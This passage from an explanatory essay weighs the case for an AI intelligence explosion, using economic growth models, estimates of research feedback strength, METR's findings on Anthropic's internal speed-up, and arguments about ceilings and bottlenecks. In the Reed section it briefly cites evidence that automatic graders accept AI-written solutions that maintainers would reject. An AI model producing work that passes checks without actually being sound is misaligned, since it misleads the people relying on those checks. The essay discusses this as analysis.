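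The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar claim about particular tasks. Some events depend partly on chance, so even the best possible predictions will often be wrong. They call this unavoidable error "irreducible error" and believe that trained people are already near the limit it sets in many fields. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections.

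Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and we score each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, so that lower scores are better. Someone who knows nothing and says 50 per cent scores 0.25 on average. Someone who says 60 per cent scores 0.22, and a perfect forecaster, who says 70 per cent, scores 0.21. The person who says 60 per cent is still ten percentage points off but has made three quarters of the possible improvement.

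This argument is stronger for elections than for science. Next year's election depends on chance in a way that the truth of a theorem or a compound's ability to kill a bacterium does not. Researchers may lack the evidence to answer a scientific question, but they can run experiments to get more evidence, and a more able researcher may choose better experiments.

### Room above the best people

People have misjudged such limits before. José Raúl Capablanca, the world chess champion from 1921 to 1927, feared that masters would soon play so well that almost every game would end in a draw. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human champion. The best programs now draw so often that organisers make them start from unbalanced positions, so there does seem to be a ceiling, but it is much higher than Capablanca thought.

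The mathematical results of 2026 also show that more was possible than people had achieved, but they may not contradict Chollet. In the blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attributes such results to extraordinary persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. A system could have both without learning any more efficiently than a good mathematician.

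Small gains can still matter when performance is already near its ceiling. If a mathematician gets each step of an argument right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake is about one half. At 99.9 per cent, the mathematician has the same chance of completing 693 steps, about ten times as many.

Machines can also discover more without being more intelligent in Chollet's sense, by working faster, remembering more or running as many copies. Chollet replies that people already get much of this from notebooks, computers and other tools. He has a fair point about memory, but a notebook doesn't let a person think ten times as fast. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Patel estimates that an AI researcher working at ten times human speed, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human.

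How much the extra work increases discovery depends on whether it comes from faster minds or more copies of them. In the crowding model, in which progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, 50 times as many researchers would make progress about seven times as fast. If researchers instead learned and innovated 50 times as fast, progress would also be 50 times as fast, unless experiments held them back, as in Benjamin Jones's bottleneck model. Faster minds or more copies could therefore increase discovery even if intelligence had a ceiling.

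### Falling productivity and growing effort

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that machines may improve themselves but doubts that the improvement would accelerate for long. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Computer chips needed 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling on schedule, and he sees little reason to expect AI research to escape the same problem. Each generation of machines would be better at research, but the remaining ideas would be harder to find.

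This is a serious objection to the proportionality thesis, because Good's argument leaves out growing difficulty. But the record Thorstad relies on comes from research by people, whose number does not rise just because chips improve. If the technology itself does the research, each improvement also adds research effort, and the outcome depends on whether effort or difficulty grows faster.

The idea production function gives the exact condition. Suppose that research effort is always proportional to the level of technology, so that S = k · A. Putting this into the equation gives

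dA/dt = c · k^λ · A^(λ+φ)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = c · k^λ · A^(λ+φ−1)

If λ + φ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If the sum is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if it is less than 1, the growth rate falls. Growth can therefore accelerate even while ideas are getting harder to find (φ below 1).

In the table of research productivity by Bloom and colleagues, transistors per chip have a φ of 0.8 if λ is 1, so φ + λ is 1.8. If research effort had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, each doubling would have taken 57 per cent as long as the one before. If the first had taken two years, all the later ones together would have taken another 2.7 years, ignoring physical limits. Corn yields have a φ of −6.2, so φ + λ is −5.2. Even if effort rose in proportion to yields, each doubling would take about 74 times as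 long as the last.

The answer does not require λ to be 1. When φ is below 1, the condition holds exactly when the return to research, λ/(1−φ), exceeds 1. Steady growth is enough to determine this ratio, which is 5 for chips and 0.14 for corn.

Research effort did not rise in proportion to progress in either chipmaking or corn breeding. Chip makers' research effort rose 18-fold while the transistor count rose about two-million-fold, and taller corn does not help breeders develop new corn. Thorstad's objection is therefore decisive for technologies that contribute nothing to their own research. Whether it also holds for AI depends on how much research effort rises when the models improve, which is not known.

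### How strong is the feedback in AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues model the feedback as the product of three elasticities. If the product exceeds 1, AI progress would keep accelerating even if staff and computing power did not grow. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

The first elasticity, the return to research, is estimated at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and computing for experiments. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing to train an equally capable model. The second elasticity is how much this efficiency raises capability. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. The third is how much each extra point raises research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence on it. Given the other two estimates, acceleration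 sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual figure. When Anthropic released its Claude Code programming tool in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI clearly helped engineers. About 16 ECI points later, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9 per cent per point, a little over half of what the condition requires. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point has been rising. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

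The technologist and novelist Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback is much weaker and would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. From January to July 2026, the longest tasks they could complete 80 per cent of the time stayed at around 15 minutes, although a model released by Anthropic managed three-hour tasks on METR's coding tests.

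The productivity figure could account for much of the gap between the two estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If those figures replace four in the same calculation, the feedback would have to be about 3.6 to 7 times as strong, which overlaps with Naam's range.

Feedback can speed up research a great deal without sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this with a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. Above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next, and below 1 they fade. If the number is one half, each improvement leads to another half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on, for a total of twice the original. AI would double the pace of progress, which would then level off unless other inputs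 grew faster.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and found that the pace of improvement in the company's models had nearly doubled. Since October 2025 they have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index like the ECI, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

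These figures fit feedback at roughly half the critical strength, close to the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. Naam's estimate puts the feedback at only a tenth to a fifth of the critical strength, which by the same arithmetic would make progress 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast. That is below METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, which includes its other uncertainties. But the arithmetic assumes that the feedback has had time to take full effect. If the feedback is still getting stronger, a doubling in the speed of progress today could be an early stage of a larger speed-up.

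Naam, writing in September, saw no acceleration in the public record. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that this was a defensible reading of the released models, and that the acceleration is clear only when the chart includes Anthropic's internal models. Outsiders cannot check the internal models' scores. Anthropic also removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public report. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to know by how much. He defends the redactions by saying the details would show competitors how to go faster.

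The newest productivity figures are higher still. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. That doubling meets the 15 per cent condition if the new model scores less than about 4.5 ECI points above the old one. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments.

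Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have also estimated a model of this feedback. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports their conclusion that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, so each unit of progress takes more research effort than the last. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but one could still happen if research effort rises fast enough.

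### How long could an acceleration last?

Even if the feedback passed the critical strength, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the work until that part has little room left for improvement. For example, if a program already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Progress then depends on the parts that AI has not improved.

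The time needed to build each generation also limits progress. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which designers double their own speed after two years, again after one year, then after six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that such growth requires the time between generations to shrink rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it could not become infinite by any fixed date.

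### Better AI research and other kinds of discovery

An AI system that becomes much better at AI research may not become equally good at other sciences. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve AI itself from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones, because only the narrow ones feed back into improving AI.

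Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks this is likely. He argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that the records they would need to practise most work outside programming do not exist. He compares learning such work from written descriptions to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. He adds that an isolated AI system could not easily tell whether it was improving, and cites evidence that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written solutions that automatic graders accept.

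One objection is that a sufficiently able system could learn a new job quickly once it started, as people do. Reed answers that researchers would need varied, real problems to find out which learning methods work. His argument is weaker for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without contact with the outside world. A system that improves itself inside a data centre might therefore far surpass human mathematicians but remain ordinary at judging which drug to test in patients.
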